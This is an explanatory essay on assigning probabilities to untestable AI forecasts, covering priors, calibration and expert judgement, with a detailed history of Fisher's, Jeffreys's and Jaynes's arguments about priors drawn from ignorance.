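# Probabilities for AI forecasts that cannot be tested: defending a prior and questioning experts

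## What makes an AI forecast untestable, and what a prior does in it

A probability forecast puts a number between 0 and 1 on a claim about the future, and people usually judge such forecasts by waiting to see what happens. A meteorologist who gives a 30% chance of rain learns by the next evening whether it rained, and after a year has a few hundred results to review. Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are never tested this way, such as the probability that machines will match people at every task by 2050, or that AI will wipe out humanity this century. Governments, companies and research funders have to act on some view of these questions, even if they only set them aside, well before events could confirm or refute that view.

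The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* grants that a 10% estimate for human extinction over a few decades would make AI a top priority for society. But it argues that nobody has shown good grounds for that figure or any other.

### Four ways a forecast escapes testing

Forecasters say a question resolves when someone settles it as true or false under rules stated in advance. AI questions can be hard to resolve for four reasons.

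Some AI forecasts resolve too late to be useful. Suppose somebody gives a 40% chance that by 2070 machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The claim may be clear enough, and someone can presumably check it in 2070, but that won't help a government that has to plan its schools and tax system this decade. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers reviewed and fact-checked, warn that the uncertainty may outlast the decisions that depend on it. Betting markets don't obviously help. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a prediction platform, points out that a reward payable in 2050 gives a forecaster almost no incentive today. It also compares such a market with ordinary futures, where traders can correct a bad price because it has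 to meet the actual market price when the contract expires. The price of a bet on an event in 2050 has no such check in the meantime, so noise and sentiment may dominate it.

Other forecasts are too vague to resolve. The standard example is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Sarma and colleagues define AGI primarily as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains, but reasonable people could disagree about whether a given system meets the "most" and "wide" criteria. Progress is also uneven, so a system that beats people in 80% of domains might be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

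Defining a vague question precisely can make it testable, but it can also turn it into a different question. The forecasting site Metaculus, for example, has a question on whether machines will reach parity with human intelligence before 2040, which it resolves using graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. When *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* discussed the question, more than 1,300 forecasters had given it a combined 96%. The essay accepts that figure but argues that it means little for policy, because exam results don't even show whether AI will replace workers. Even perfect definitions would not end the disagreement. According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

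Other forecasts depend on a condition that may never hold. One example is the probability of an AI catastrophe if governments halt the training of larger models next year. If they don't halt it, neither a forecast of 2% nor one of 40% can be scored. Nobody can observe what happens both with and without a halt, so the two can't be compared directly. This is a problem because decision-makers need conditional questions most. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking more of them, because knowing that an event has a 20% chance does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a particular course of action would change that chance.

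Finally, some forecasts, such as human extinction caused by AI, would leave no one to score them if they came true. Only the extinction outcome has this problem. If people are still around in 2100, the question "will AI cause human extinction by 2100?" resolves as no. This makes things worse, because a forecaster who says 0% gets a perfect score in every future where someone is left to score the forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) mentions a man in Britain who placed a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. He could lose his stake, but he probably could not have enjoyed any winnings.

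A single question can have all of these problems. "If someone builds AGI, will it cause human extinction by 2100?" is vague and conditional, might not resolve until 2100, and could not be scored by anyone if the answer were yes. Better wording would remove much of the vagueness but would not solve the scoring problem.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

If a probability can't be derived from outcomes, it has to come from the forecaster's initial belief and the evidence since then. Bayes' rule describes how to combine the two.

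The *prior* is the probability a person gives to a hypothesis before considering a particular piece of evidence. The *likelihood* is how probable that evidence is if the hypothesis is true. In everyday English "likelihood" means the same as "probability", but here it measures how well the hypothesis predicts the evidence, and an improbable hypothesis can still predict the evidence very well. The *posterior* is the probability the person gives to the hypothesis after combining the prior with the evidence.

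The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. To get back from odds to a probability, divide the first number by the sum of both: a horse at 7 to 5 to win, in the example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) uses, has a 7/12 chance of winning. In this form the rule is one multiplication:

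posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

In an invented example, a forecaster starts with a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, that machines will match people at every task by 2040. Then an AI system finishes a month-long software project without help. The forecaster thinks there was an 80% chance of seeing this by now if the hypothesis is true and a 20% chance if it is false, so the evidence is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 9 by 4 gives 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

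Counting possible worlds gives the same answer. Out of 100 worlds, the hypothesis is true in 10, and 8 of those contain the software project. It is false in the other 90, and 18 of those contain the project. Someone who has seen the project must be in one of these 26 worlds, and the hypothesis is true in 8 of them, or about 31%.

Suppose two other people see the same evidence. One starts at odds of 1 to 99 and ends at 4 to 99, just under 4%. The other starts at even odds and ends at 80%. Both handled the evidence correctly, and almost all of the gap between 4% and 80% comes from where they started. More evidence would bring their estimates closer. After five independent pieces of equal strength, the likelihood ratio is 4 to the fifth power, or 1,024, and their estimates are about 91% and 99.9%. In a field with a steady supply of results, people can worry less about priors because the results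 eventually outweigh them. Untestable AI forecasts have no such supply, so the prior still determines a large part of the final number.

A second difficulty is that the likelihoods are rarely known for evidence about AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one attraction of Bayes' rule is that people with different priors can often agree on the likelihoods, since scientists design experiments so that the likelihoods are known. Sarma and colleagues discuss a different kind of evidence, the absence of any clear effect of AI on aggregate economic statistics. One would expect this if AI is going to spread slowly, but also in the early years of a technology that later transforms the economy, because firms need time to reorganise around it. When both hypotheses predict an observation about equally well, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the observation barely changes anyone's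 probabilities. Sarma and colleagues also raise the possibility that the field lacks shared standards for what counts as evidence, in which case people will disagree about the likelihood ratios as well as the priors.

The rules of probability don't determine which prior a person should start with. They require only *coherence*, which means that no set of bets accepted at the person's probabilities is certain to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* shows how little this requires with the example of someone who has seen a hundred ravens, all of them black. Under some coherent priors, this person should become more confident that the next raven will be black, and under others they should not. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians require more, typically that people spread their belief evenly over the possibilities unless they have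 a reason to do otherwise. This rule is called the principle of indifference, and the statistician R. A. Fisher refused to accept it as a source of priors.

### What the number measures

This dispute stems from an older one about what a probability is. Three answers are relevant to forecasts, and they differ on events that happen only once.

On the *frequency* view, a probability is the share of cases in a long series in which something happens, such as the share of many coin tosses that land heads. Under this view, a one-off event has no probability. Richard von Mises, who held a strict version of the view, wrote that the "probability of death" of a single person "has no meaning at all for us".

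John Maynard Keynes and Rudolf Carnap treated probability as a *logical relation*, the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis. On their view, a one-off event has a probability, but only relative to stated evidence, and everyone with the same evidence should reach the same figure.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti treated probability as a person's *degree of belief*, which de Finetti measured by the price at which the person would buy or sell a bet on an event. On this view, a one-off event has a probability for each person with an opinion about it, and two people can give different figures without either being mistaken.

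A published probability of AGI or of extinction is nearly always a degree of belief. Readers may think it is better grounded than that, because many of the percentages they meet elsewhere, such as accident rates, come from counting. This is a large part of the complaint in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Unlike von Mises, the essay largely accepts that unique events can have probabilities. It objects that these probabilities are unreliable and lack justification, which more evidence or better theory could in principle change.

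### Why one forecast cannot be calibrated

We can still check degrees of belief against the facts. Ramsey imagined a person who habitually infers that yellow toadstools are unwholesome, and asked how confident that person should be. His answer was the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. *Calibration* is this match between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

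Ramsey's example is about a habit, and nobody can judge a habit from one toadstool. A single coin toss comes up heads either 0% or 100% of the time, whatever the coin's bias, and a single forecast has the same problem. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been sound, since that should occur three times in ten. The arrival of AGI, if it comes, will add only one result to a forecaster's record, and even ten results are limited evidence. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% about ten unrelated events will see five or fewer of them happen roughly 15% of the time.

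### Justified numbers and skilled forecasters

People often confuse whether anyone can justify a probability with whether the person who gives it has shown skill at forecasting.

Justifying a probability means giving reasons that others can check. Car insurers do this by counting past accidents among similar drivers, a group that forecasters call a reference class. Asteroid forecasts can also draw on physical theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate the frequency of large ones, and they can estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* claims that extinction from AI has neither a reference class nor a theory. The claim about reference classes is a bit too strong, since the essay also says that the fit of a reference class is a matter of degree. A reference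 class that fits poorly still justifies a weak prior.

Someone who sets odds for the Kentucky Derby doesn't need to explain them if they keep turning out well. But a good record only supports forecasts about similar questions. The essay imagines a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without giving evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe it, because predicting elections is too unlike predicting aliens. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues argue that a forecaster may be well calibrated on whether an AI system will pass a given score on a given test by next year, but badly calibrated on when machines will reach human-level intelligence. They also cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI timelines, in which the experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

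A newcomer can have a careful argument but no track record, while a forecaster with an excellent record may be unable to explain where a figure came from. Whether the argument or the record matters more depends on who is using the forecast. A company making a private bet might reasonably rely on the record alone. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a better reason than "this forecaster is usually right."

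Producing one of these numbers, or judging somebody else's, involves roughly the following steps:

1. Decide whether a starting probability can be defended without data, against Fisher's objection that it can't.
2. Build a prior from whatever evidence there is, however thin.
3. Word the question so that everyone answers the same one. Surveys of AI researchers show how far the wording can move the answer.
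4. Check how people handle very small probabilities and long chains of conditions, and who is on the panel.
5. Question the experts by a structured procedure, known as expert elicitation.
6. Combine their answers when they disagree.
7. Judge the forecasters while the outcome is still unknown.
8. Report the number, and decide which decisions it is good enough for.

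## Fisher's case against priors drawn from ignorance

Ronald Fisher (1890–1962), an English statistician and geneticist, accepted Bayes' rule as arithmetic but objected to taking the prior from the principle of indifference and then calculating as though somebody had found the possibilities to be equally probable. This method was called *inverse probability* because it reasons from observed effects back to the probability of their causes. Fisher attacked it from the early 1920s until the end of his life. If he was right, a forecaster who has no data about an AI catastrophe can't turn that lack of data into a starting probability.

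### Bayes's table and Laplace's definition

Thomas Bayes was an English minister whose essay on probability was published by his friend Richard Price in 1763, after Bayes's death. Bayes wanted to infer an unknown chance from a record of successes and failures, and he began with a ball thrown onto a table. Someone marks how far across the table the ball stops, then throws another ball many times and counts a success whenever it stops to the left of the mark. If the first ball is equally likely to stop anywhere, the chance of success, p, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. This even spread is called a *uniform prior*.

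Bayes then added a comment, or scholium, about events that don't involve a table. He proposed the same prior for any event whose probability we know nothing about before the trials begin. According to Zabell (2022), in *Fisher, Bayes, and Predictive Inference*, he did so because a uniform prior on p makes every possible count of successes equally probable, which he thought was the right way to represent knowing nothing about an event's probability. Before ten trials, for example, each count from 0 to 10 has a probability of 1/11.

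Pierre-Simon Laplace found the theorem independently in 1774 and applied the uniform prior far more widely. He defined probability by counting equally possible cases, meaning cases whose existence we are equally uncertain about. He also used the uniform prior to derive the rule of succession, which Venn, Keynes and many others ridiculed (Zabell 1989, *The Rule of Succession*). Inverse probability nevertheless dominated statistical thinking into the twentieth century (Fienberg 2006, *When Did Bayesian Inference Become “Bayesian”?*).

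Fisher admired Bayes and blamed Laplace. Because Bayes never published his theory, Fisher (1930) inferred in *Inverse Probability* that he doubted it. Aldrich (2008), in *R. A. Fisher on Bayes and Bayes’ Theorem*, knows of no evidence for this except that the theory was published after Bayes’s death, and suspects wishful thinking on Fisher’s part.

### Boole, Venn and the question of who won

Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, credited George Boole, John Venn and the mathematician George Chrystal with "decisive criticism" of priors drawn from ignorance. Fisher (1936), in *Uncertain Inference*, quotes Boole's objection from *The Laws of Thought* (1854). When the data are incomplete and we fill the gap with a hypothesis, the answer generally depends on which hypothesis we choose. Boole did not believe that the theory of probability could guide the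 choice. He ironically called the usual hypothesis the "equal distribution of ignorance."

In *R. A. Fisher on the History of Inverse Probability*, Zabell (1989) doubts that these critics achieved as much as Fisher thought. He went back to the writings of the period and found that inverse methods, at least in modified form, stayed theoretically respectable until the 1920s. On his account, Fisher himself and then the statistician Jerzy Neyman pushed these methods aside for the next quarter of a century. The critics weren't a united school either. In the preface to *The Logic of Chance* (1866), quoted in *George Boole and the Development of Probability Theory*, Venn says that he had scarcely come into contact with Boole's opinions.

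Some of Fisher's recollections fit Zabell's version better than Fisher's own. Fisher learned inverse probability at school as an ordinary part of the subject, and he complained that the economist Francis Edgeworth was still defending it in 1908. The mathematician Julian Coolidge wrote that people used Bayes's formula "with a sigh" because they had nothing else. So the method's weakness was familiar, but few people had given up the method because of it.

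Karl Pearson, who held the only chair of statistics in England, even thought in 1920 that he had removed the weakness. He claimed that any continuous prior would lead to the same result as the uniform one. Zabell explains that Pearson's result was really about Bayes's table. If balls tend to collect at one end of an uneven table, the chance of success still has a uniform distribution, because the unevenness affects every throw in the same way. This doesn't help with an unknown chance that was not fixed by a first ball. Pearson eventually accepted the distinction and thanked Ethel Newbold for pointing it out.

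### The quarrel with Pearson's group

Fisher had not always opposed priors drawn from ignorance. In his first paper, in 1912, he proposed estimating an unknown quantity by the value that would make the observed data most probable, a method he later named maximum likelihood. He used the phrase "inverse probability" in that paper, and in 1922 he admitted that he had based the method on that idea.

Edwards (1997) argues in *What Did Fisher Mean by “Inverse Probability” in 1912–1922?* that this confession misleads modern readers. Even in 1912, Fisher wrote that his "relative probability" could compare one value with another but could not give the probability that the unknown lay in some range, which a posterior distribution would give. On Edwards's reading, Fisher then used "inverse probability" to mean something close to what he called likelihood from 1921.

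In 1915 Fisher worked out how the correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two quantities move together, varies from one sample to another. He also included an estimate by his own method. In 1917 Pearson and several colleagues treated this estimate as if it came from a uniform prior, objected that such a prior went against common experience, and tried alternatives. *R. A. Fisher and the Fiducial Argument* (Zabell, 1992) quotes Fisher's furious reply. One sample had a correlation of 0.600, but after applying their preferred prior, the group reported 0.462, only 0.002 above the value they had assumed most probable before looking at the sample.

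Pearson turned down Fisher's papers in 1918 and 1920, and Fisher published his definition of likelihood in an Italian journal instead. Zabell thinks the break with Pearson explains at least part of Fisher's hostility to Bayesian methods. Stigler, in *Fisher in 1921*, traces much of the 1922 paper to a challenge that Pearson issued in 1916, an influence Fisher didn't acknowledge. Whatever Fisher's motives, the example of 0.600 and 0.462 is a fair warning, because a reader who saw only 0.462 would suppose it described the sample.

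### Changing the scale

Fisher's best-known argument in 1922 is that the uniform prior contradicts itself. Suppose we know nothing about p, the share of successes in some population. A uniform prior on p gives a 10% probability that p is below 0.1.

But p is only one way of measuring this quantity. We could equally use an angle θ, defined by

sin θ = 2p − 1

As p goes from 0 to 1, θ goes from −90° to 90°, and every value of p has exactly one θ. The angle is useful in practice because the random error in an estimate of θ is about the same size wherever θ lies. Anyone who knows nothing about p knows nothing about θ either, so the rule that gave p a uniform prior should give θ one too. If p is below 0.1, sin θ is below −0.8 and θ is below about −53°. That range covers about 37 of the 180 degrees, so the probability that p is below 0.1 is now about 20%.

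The difference persists once data come in. Translated back into p, the uniform prior on θ has the density

1 / (π√(p(1 − p)))

which is lowest at p = 0.5 and climbs steeply towards 0 and 1. To get a posterior after x successes in n trials, we multiply the prior by pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ. With the uniform prior on p, the result peaks at x/n. With the uniform prior on θ, the exponents fall by a half each, and the peak moves to

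(x − ½) / (n − 1)

provided that there was at least one success and one failure. With 1 success in 10 trials, the most probable p is 10% under one prior and 5.6% under the other. With 100 successes in 1,000 trials the figures are 10% and 9.96%, so a large sample nearly removes the disagreement. With no sample, the whole of it remains.

Zabell points out that the physiologist Johannes von Kries had made the objection long before Fisher, with an example from physics. A uniform prior on the density of a substance is not uniform on the volume of one kilogram of it, even though each quantity is the reciprocal of the other.

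The same problem arises with AI timelines. A hypothetical forecaster believes that progress towards some capability is steady and that the wait will be between 10 and 100 years, but knows nothing else. A uniform prior on the length of the wait gives an 11% chance that the capability arrives within 20 years. The forecaster doesn't know the speed of progress either, and a uniform prior on the speed gives a 56% chance from the same information.

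Fisher also applied the argument to plain hypotheses. Suppose two hypotheses, X and Y, start with equal probability, and someone then divides X into two variants that predict the evidence equally well. Counting each variant as a separate possibility doubles X's weight relative to Y, although nobody has learned anything. Somebody who gives even odds to "AI catastrophe" and "no AI catastrophe" would raise the probability of catastrophe to 67% by listing deliberate misuse and loss of control separately. Fisher complained that nobody had given a test for telling relevant distinctions from irrelevant ones.

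Bayes's scholium may answer the change-of-scale argument. Aldrich notes that Fisher never described the scholium's reasoning, and that Anthony Edwards and Stephen Stigler both think this reasoning protects the uniform prior on p. Bayes required every possible number of successes to be equally probable, and that number doesn't depend on whether we describe the chance by p or by θ. In two trials, a uniform prior on p gives 0, 1 and 2 successes a probability of 1/3 each. A uniform prior on θ gives them 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, so it fails the requirement. I think this is a good defence of Bayes against the charge of inconsistency.

 

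It does leave open why ignorance should mean equal probabilities for the counts rather than for some other feature of the data.

### Ignorance is not knowledge of equal chances

Even a rule that always gave the same answer would not have satisfied Fisher. A uniform prior on p is a definite claim. Fisher took it to mean that, among the populations we might have been dealing with, those with p between 0.1 and 0.2 are exactly as common as those with p between 0.8 and 0.9. This would be valuable knowledge, and he objected to deriving it from complete ignorance.

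In 1930 Fisher objected that Laplace's definition of probability requires us to know which cases are equally possible before we know that they are equally probable. We could then call them equally possible only because we have no reason to think otherwise, which reduces probability to a subjective judgement. Fisher thought this ruled the definition out, because for him a probability was a frequency in an imagined infinite population. A follower of Ramsey or de Finetti would accept that probability is subjective and wouldn't see this as a problem.

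In *Two New Properties of Mathematical Likelihood*, Fisher (1934) also argued that Bayes's postulate could not be an axiom, because the truth of an axiom should be obvious to everyone who understands it, and many writers who understood the postulate had rejected it. Its defenders often replied that the choice of prior hardly matters once the sample is large. Fisher asked "what the expression is doing in our reasoning at all" if it makes no difference whether the prior is right or wrong. He thought it would be more natural to conclude that we can draw valid inferences from the data alone.

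He kept to this position in his books, which Aldrich traces. In *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925), he declared that inverse probability rests on an error and that statisticians must reject it completely. He regarded *The Design of Experiments* (1935) as practical proof that scientists could reason from observations to theories without Bayes's axiom. In *Statistical Methods and Scientific Inference* (1956), he was milder towards Laplace but still distinguished people who require objective evidence for a probability from those who think indifference is enough.

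### The priors Fisher accepted

Fisher accepted a prior when he knew where it came from. If we know that a population was drawn at random from a larger collection whose make-up we also know, we can calculate a posterior. Fisher called this "a perfectly direct argument" rather than inverse probability. Bayes's table meets this condition because the throw of the first ball determines p.

Genetics, Fisher's other field, has many such cases. Suppose black coat colour in mice is dominant over brown, and two black mice each carry one hidden gene for brown. Of every four offspring, on average, one carries two black genes, two carry one of each, and one is brown. A black mouse from this pair therefore has a prior probability of 1/3 of carrying two black genes. A breeder mates it with a brown mouse and gets seven offspring, all black. That result is certain if the mouse has two black genes and has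 a probability of 1/128 if it has one. The odds that it has two therefore rise from 1:2 to 64:1, a probability of about 98.5%.

Mendel's laws give the prior of 1/3, and breeders can check it by counting mice, so no step here relies on ignorance. If a geneticist had started from 50% on the grounds that the mouse either has two black genes or doesn't, the answer would have been wrong, and further litters could have shown the error.

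### Jeffreys and the third observation

Fisher's most serious opponent on these questions was Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist who, like Keynes, held the logical view of probability. Howie (2002), in *The Fisher–Jeffreys Exchange, 1932–1934*, traces their dispute to Jeffreys's work on earthquakes. Jeffreys wanted to use seismic records to study the Earth's interior, but the existing calculations of the average travel times of seismic waves might be wrong by up to 30 seconds. He began applying inverse probability directly to the analysis of data, and he and Fisher disagreed about one of the applications.

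Jeffreys considered three measurements of the same quantity. The errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, but we know neither the true value nor σ, the typical size of an error. Before we measure anything, the third measurement is equally likely to be the lowest, the middle or the highest, so the probability that it falls between the first two is one third. Jeffreys held that this is still true after we have seen the first two, whatever they are, because someone with no idea of σ can't tell whether the gap between them is wide or narrow.

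This requirement leads to a prior that is uniform for the true value and proportional to 1/σ for the size of the error, so σ is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 seconds as between 10 and 100. With that prior, the probability is exactly one third for every possible pair of first measurements. A prior of this 1/σ form also gives the same probabilities under some changes of scale. In the AI timeline example, a prior proportional to 1/(length of the wait) gives a 30% chance of arrival within 20 years, and so does the matching prior on the speed of progress.

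Fisher replied that Jeffreys had mistaken an average for a fact about each case. On average, the third measurement does fall between the first two in one set out of three. But for a given pair, the chance depends on how far apart the two measurements are. If they lie 0.1σ on either side of the true value, the third will fall between them about 8% of the time, and if they lie 2σ on either side, about 95% of the time. Fisher thought a prior on σ could only mean a statement about how often σ takes each value in the world, and a correct average over all pairs does not give that information.

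Jeffreys meant his prior to describe what a person who doesn't know σ should believe, not how often σ takes any value. Such a person can't use the fact that the chance is 8% for some pairs and 95% for others. Each man was right on his own definition of probability, so the exchange could not settle much. Jeffreys's prior does have a problem that a forecaster would notice. If σ may take any positive value, the total probability is infinite instead of 1, and the prior can't give an ordinary probability for anything before the measurements arrive. The limits of 10 and 100 years avoided this problem in the timeline example, but the answer of 30% depends on them.

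### Likelihood and fiducial probability

Fisher thought inverse probability had survived because its critics offered nothing in its place. His first substitute was likelihood. If one value of p would produce the observed result three times as often as another, it has three times the likelihood. Changing the scale doesn't affect this ratio, so the value of p with the highest likelihood is x/n whether we work with p or with θ.

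Likelihood doesn't measure how probable anything is. Fisher stressed that likelihoods don't add up as probabilities do. The likelihood of "A or B", he wrote, is like "the stature of Jackson or Johnson", which we can't know until somebody says which man they mean. A statistician can therefore use likelihood to compare two exact values of an unknown, but not to find the probability that the unknown lies between them.

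In 1930 Fisher thought he had found a way to get such probabilities, which he called *fiducial*, without a prior, at least in some cases. Suppose an instrument reads more than 1.64 units too high in 5% of its uses, whatever it is measuring, and it now reads 10. The true value can be below 8.36 only if this is one of those uses. Fisher concluded that there is a 5% probability that the true value is below 8.36. Repeating the argument with other percentages gives a whole distribution for the true value.

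Fisher's own example used correlation, the subject of his quarrel with Pearson. Four pairs of observations show a correlation of 0.99. If the correlation in the whole population were below 0.765, a sample correlation this high would occur less than once in 20 samples. The population correlation therefore has, in his sense, a 1 in 20 probability of being below 0.765.

Zabell observes that almost nothing in the 1930 paper is controversial now. Fisher had discovered a general way to build what Neyman later called confidence intervals. A fiducial probability of 5% describes the method, which goes wrong in 5% of its uses. Fisher at first interpreted it this way too, and he accepted that a fiducial probability of 5% and an inverse probability of 10% for the same claim need not contradict each other.

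Fisher ran into trouble when he wanted the 5% to apply to the particular case in front of the scientist. To justify this, he introduced the idea of a *recognizable subset* in his 1956 book. He argued that we may apply the frequency in a class to one member only if we can't pick out a smaller group containing that member in which the frequency is different. He asserted that his standard examples met this condition, but in 1963 Robert Buehler and Alan Feddersen showed that one of the most important, Student's t, does not. Student's t is the usual method for estimating an average when the size of the errors is unknown, and we can use the data to pick out groups of samples in which the stated frequency is wrong.

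Dennis Lindley had found a different fault by taking two observations from the same source, using one to produce a fiducial distribution, and then treating that distribution as a prior to combine with the other by Bayes' rule. Zabell reports that the answer depended on which observation Lindley used first. With ordinary probabilities the order makes no difference, because Bayes' rule multiplies by one likelihood and then the other. To extend his argument to problems with several unknowns, Fisher also had to give up the guarantee about long-run frequencies. Zabell calls fiducial inference Fisher's "one great failure", and it dropped out of mainstream theory soon after he died.

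By then Fisher had moved closer to Jeffreys than either would have expected in 1933. For one problem in the 1956 book, the fiducial method gives the same answer as a prior of Jeffreys's 1/σ type, which Fisher had rejected much earlier.

### A forecast with no data

Fisher's methods offer very little help with a one-off forecast. A fiducial argument needs a measurement whose errors follow a known pattern, and no one has such a measurement of the chance of human extinction. Likelihood needs an observation, and even then it only compares how probable that observation is under different hypotheses. In the earlier example of the month-long software project, Fisher could have accepted that the evidence was four times as probable if machines will match people by 2040 as if they won't. He could not have accepted the 31% probability that they will, which followed from a prior of 10%.

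Fisher might also have objected to the factor of four. "Machines won't match people by 2040" covers arrival in 2041, arrival in 2090 and no arrival at all, and the software project has a different probability in each case. To combine these probabilities into a single figure, the forecaster has to weight each possibility, and those weights are another prior, which raises the same problem as Jackson and Johnson.

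Fisher thought it was an old mistake to assume that every uncertain judgement must take the form of a probability, so he would not have been embarrassed to have no number. In 1936 he doubted that even probability and likelihood together would cover every kind of uncertainty.

How much Fisher's objections damage a forecast depends on where the number came from. They badly undermine a forecast of 50% made only because nobody knows, since dividing one of the possibilities in two would change the answer. They do less harm to someone who offers 10% as a considered opinion. That person can choose a distribution for the length of the wait and convert it into one for the speed of progress without contradiction, because they didn't claim to derive the scale from ignorance. Fisher would still have denied that their opinion was a probability, but that objection depends on his definition of probability.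 They can't, however, claim that the rules of probability oblige others to start from 10% too.

A forecaster who relies on past cases is closer to what Fisher allowed, but his condition about recognizable subsets is hard to meet. Suppose a known share of major technologies has caused a disaster of a given size. We can apply that share to AI only if we can't identify a smaller group of technologies that includes AI and has a different share. Software that can act without supervision looks like such a group, and it has few past members to count.

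Fisher's claim that the prior is unnecessary is the only one of his arguments that fails here. He made it about large samples, where the data alone can be enough for the inference, but without data, removing the prior leaves no probability.

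## Replies to Fisher: ways to defend a prior without data

A forecaster who wants a probability but has no data has to defend the prior itself. Harold Jeffreys and the physicist Edwin Jaynes looked for rules that would give everybody with the same information the same prior. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage asked only that each person's probabilities be consistent with one another. Savage also argued that people with very different priors will end up agreeing if they see enough of the same evidence. Keynes and others doubted that a single number was always the right thing to defend.

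### Jeffreys's rule

Jeffreys wrote *Theory of Probability*, his full Bayesian treatment of statistics, after his dispute with Fisher in 1933–34 (Aldrich, 2005, *The statistical education of Harold Jeffreys*). Fisher's best-known argument was that a uniform prior on one scale is not uniform on another. Jeffreys later addressed it in *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems* (1946), where he offered a general rule for priors that doesn't depend on the scale.

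He built the rule from a quantity that Fisher had invented. *Fisher information* measures how well an experiment would tell one value of an unknown from the values next to it. To calculate it, take the logarithm of the likelihood, find how steeply it rises or falls as the unknown changes, square that slope, and average the result over all the data the experiment might produce. Jeffreys's prior for an unknown u is proportional to the square root of the information:

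prior(u) ∝ √I(u)

Suppose a new scale divides each old unit into two. The log-likelihood now changes half as much per unit, so the squared slope falls to a quarter of its old value and its square root falls to a half. The prior is therefore half as high but covers twice the length, so every range of values keeps the same probability. Most changes of scale stretch some parts more than others, but the two effects still cancel at every point.

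For the chance of success p in a fixed number of trials, Jeffreys's rule gives a prior proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is uniform on Fisher's angle θ. Fisher had used the angle to show that ignorance doesn't favour any scale. The rule in effect chooses the angle as the scale, because the data determine it with about the same precision whatever its value.

That makes the rule consistent, but it doesn't mean that the prior describes ignorance. *Des specificites de l'approche bayesienne et de ses justifications en statistique inferentielle* (2014) argues that nobody can find a least informative prior, so any choice is a convention. It adds that Jeffreys's prior favours the values about which data would be most revealing. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) credits the statistician Dennis Lindley with an argument that Jeffreys's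 prior is minimally informative. But that argument holds only as the number of observations approaches infinity, so it doesn't apply to a forecaster who has none.

Lindley, who had attended Jeffreys's lectures in 1946–47, made a more damaging complaint in *Comment* (2009). He wrote that Jeffreys had made an error he might have recognised. Fisher information averages over all the data an experiment might produce, so Jeffreys's prior can depend on which experiment somebody plans to run.

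Suppose one researcher decides to run ten trials and gets a single success, on the last trial. Another decides to keep going until the first success, which comes on the tenth trial. Their records are identical, but the second plan has a different Fisher information, so Jeffreys's rule gives a different prior, proportional to 1/(p√(1 − p)), where p is the chance of success. The first researcher puts the chance of success on the next trial at 13.6%, and the second at 9.5%. Jeffreys regarded a chance as something real, and Lindley objected that ignorance of it should not depend on how someone planned to study it. Jeffreys's rule also depends on results that did not occur, which was his own complaint about the usual significance tests.

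The usual reply is that such differences rarely matter. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* measures the gap between Jeffreys's prior and the uniform one as half an observation of each kind, which is trivial in a sample of a thousand. It also quotes the advice that subjective information is probably crucial if the choice among such priors has a pronounced effect on the answer. This policy is sensible for statisticians, but it doesn't help defend a prior when there are no data, because the answer then depends entirely on the choice of prior.

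The rule also needs an experiment to produce a prior. A forecaster can at best treat a one-off event as a single trial with an unknown chance. Jeffreys's prior for that chance is symmetrical, so the event gets a probability of 50%, the same as under the principle of indifference. If the forecaster lists two kinds of catastrophe and one outcome without a catastrophe, the corresponding Jeffreys prior gives each a probability of one third, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 67% again.

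### Maximum entropy

Jaynes wanted a method that could handle partial knowledge as well as ignorance. In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), he started from a requirement he thought nobody could dispute: if we know exactly the same things about two problems, we should assign them the same priors. His main tool was the principle of maximum entropy, from *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957). In that paper's abstract, he described the resulting estimate as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information".

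The *entropy* of a list of probabilities is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

and it is larger when the probability is spread more evenly. To find a prior, list the possibilities, write down what you know as conditions that the probabilities must satisfy, and choose the probabilities with the highest entropy that satisfy them.

An imaginary spinner lands on 1, 2 or 3 and has averaged 2.5 over many spins. Many sets of probabilities fit this average. The spinner might land on 2 and 3 half the time each, or on 1 a quarter of the time and 3 the rest. Maximum entropy gives 11.6% for 1, 26.8% for 2 and 61.6% for 3, so it doesn't rule out any number that the average allows. Jaynes's proof implies that, among all the long runs of spins that average 2.5, far more have frequencies close to these than close to any others.

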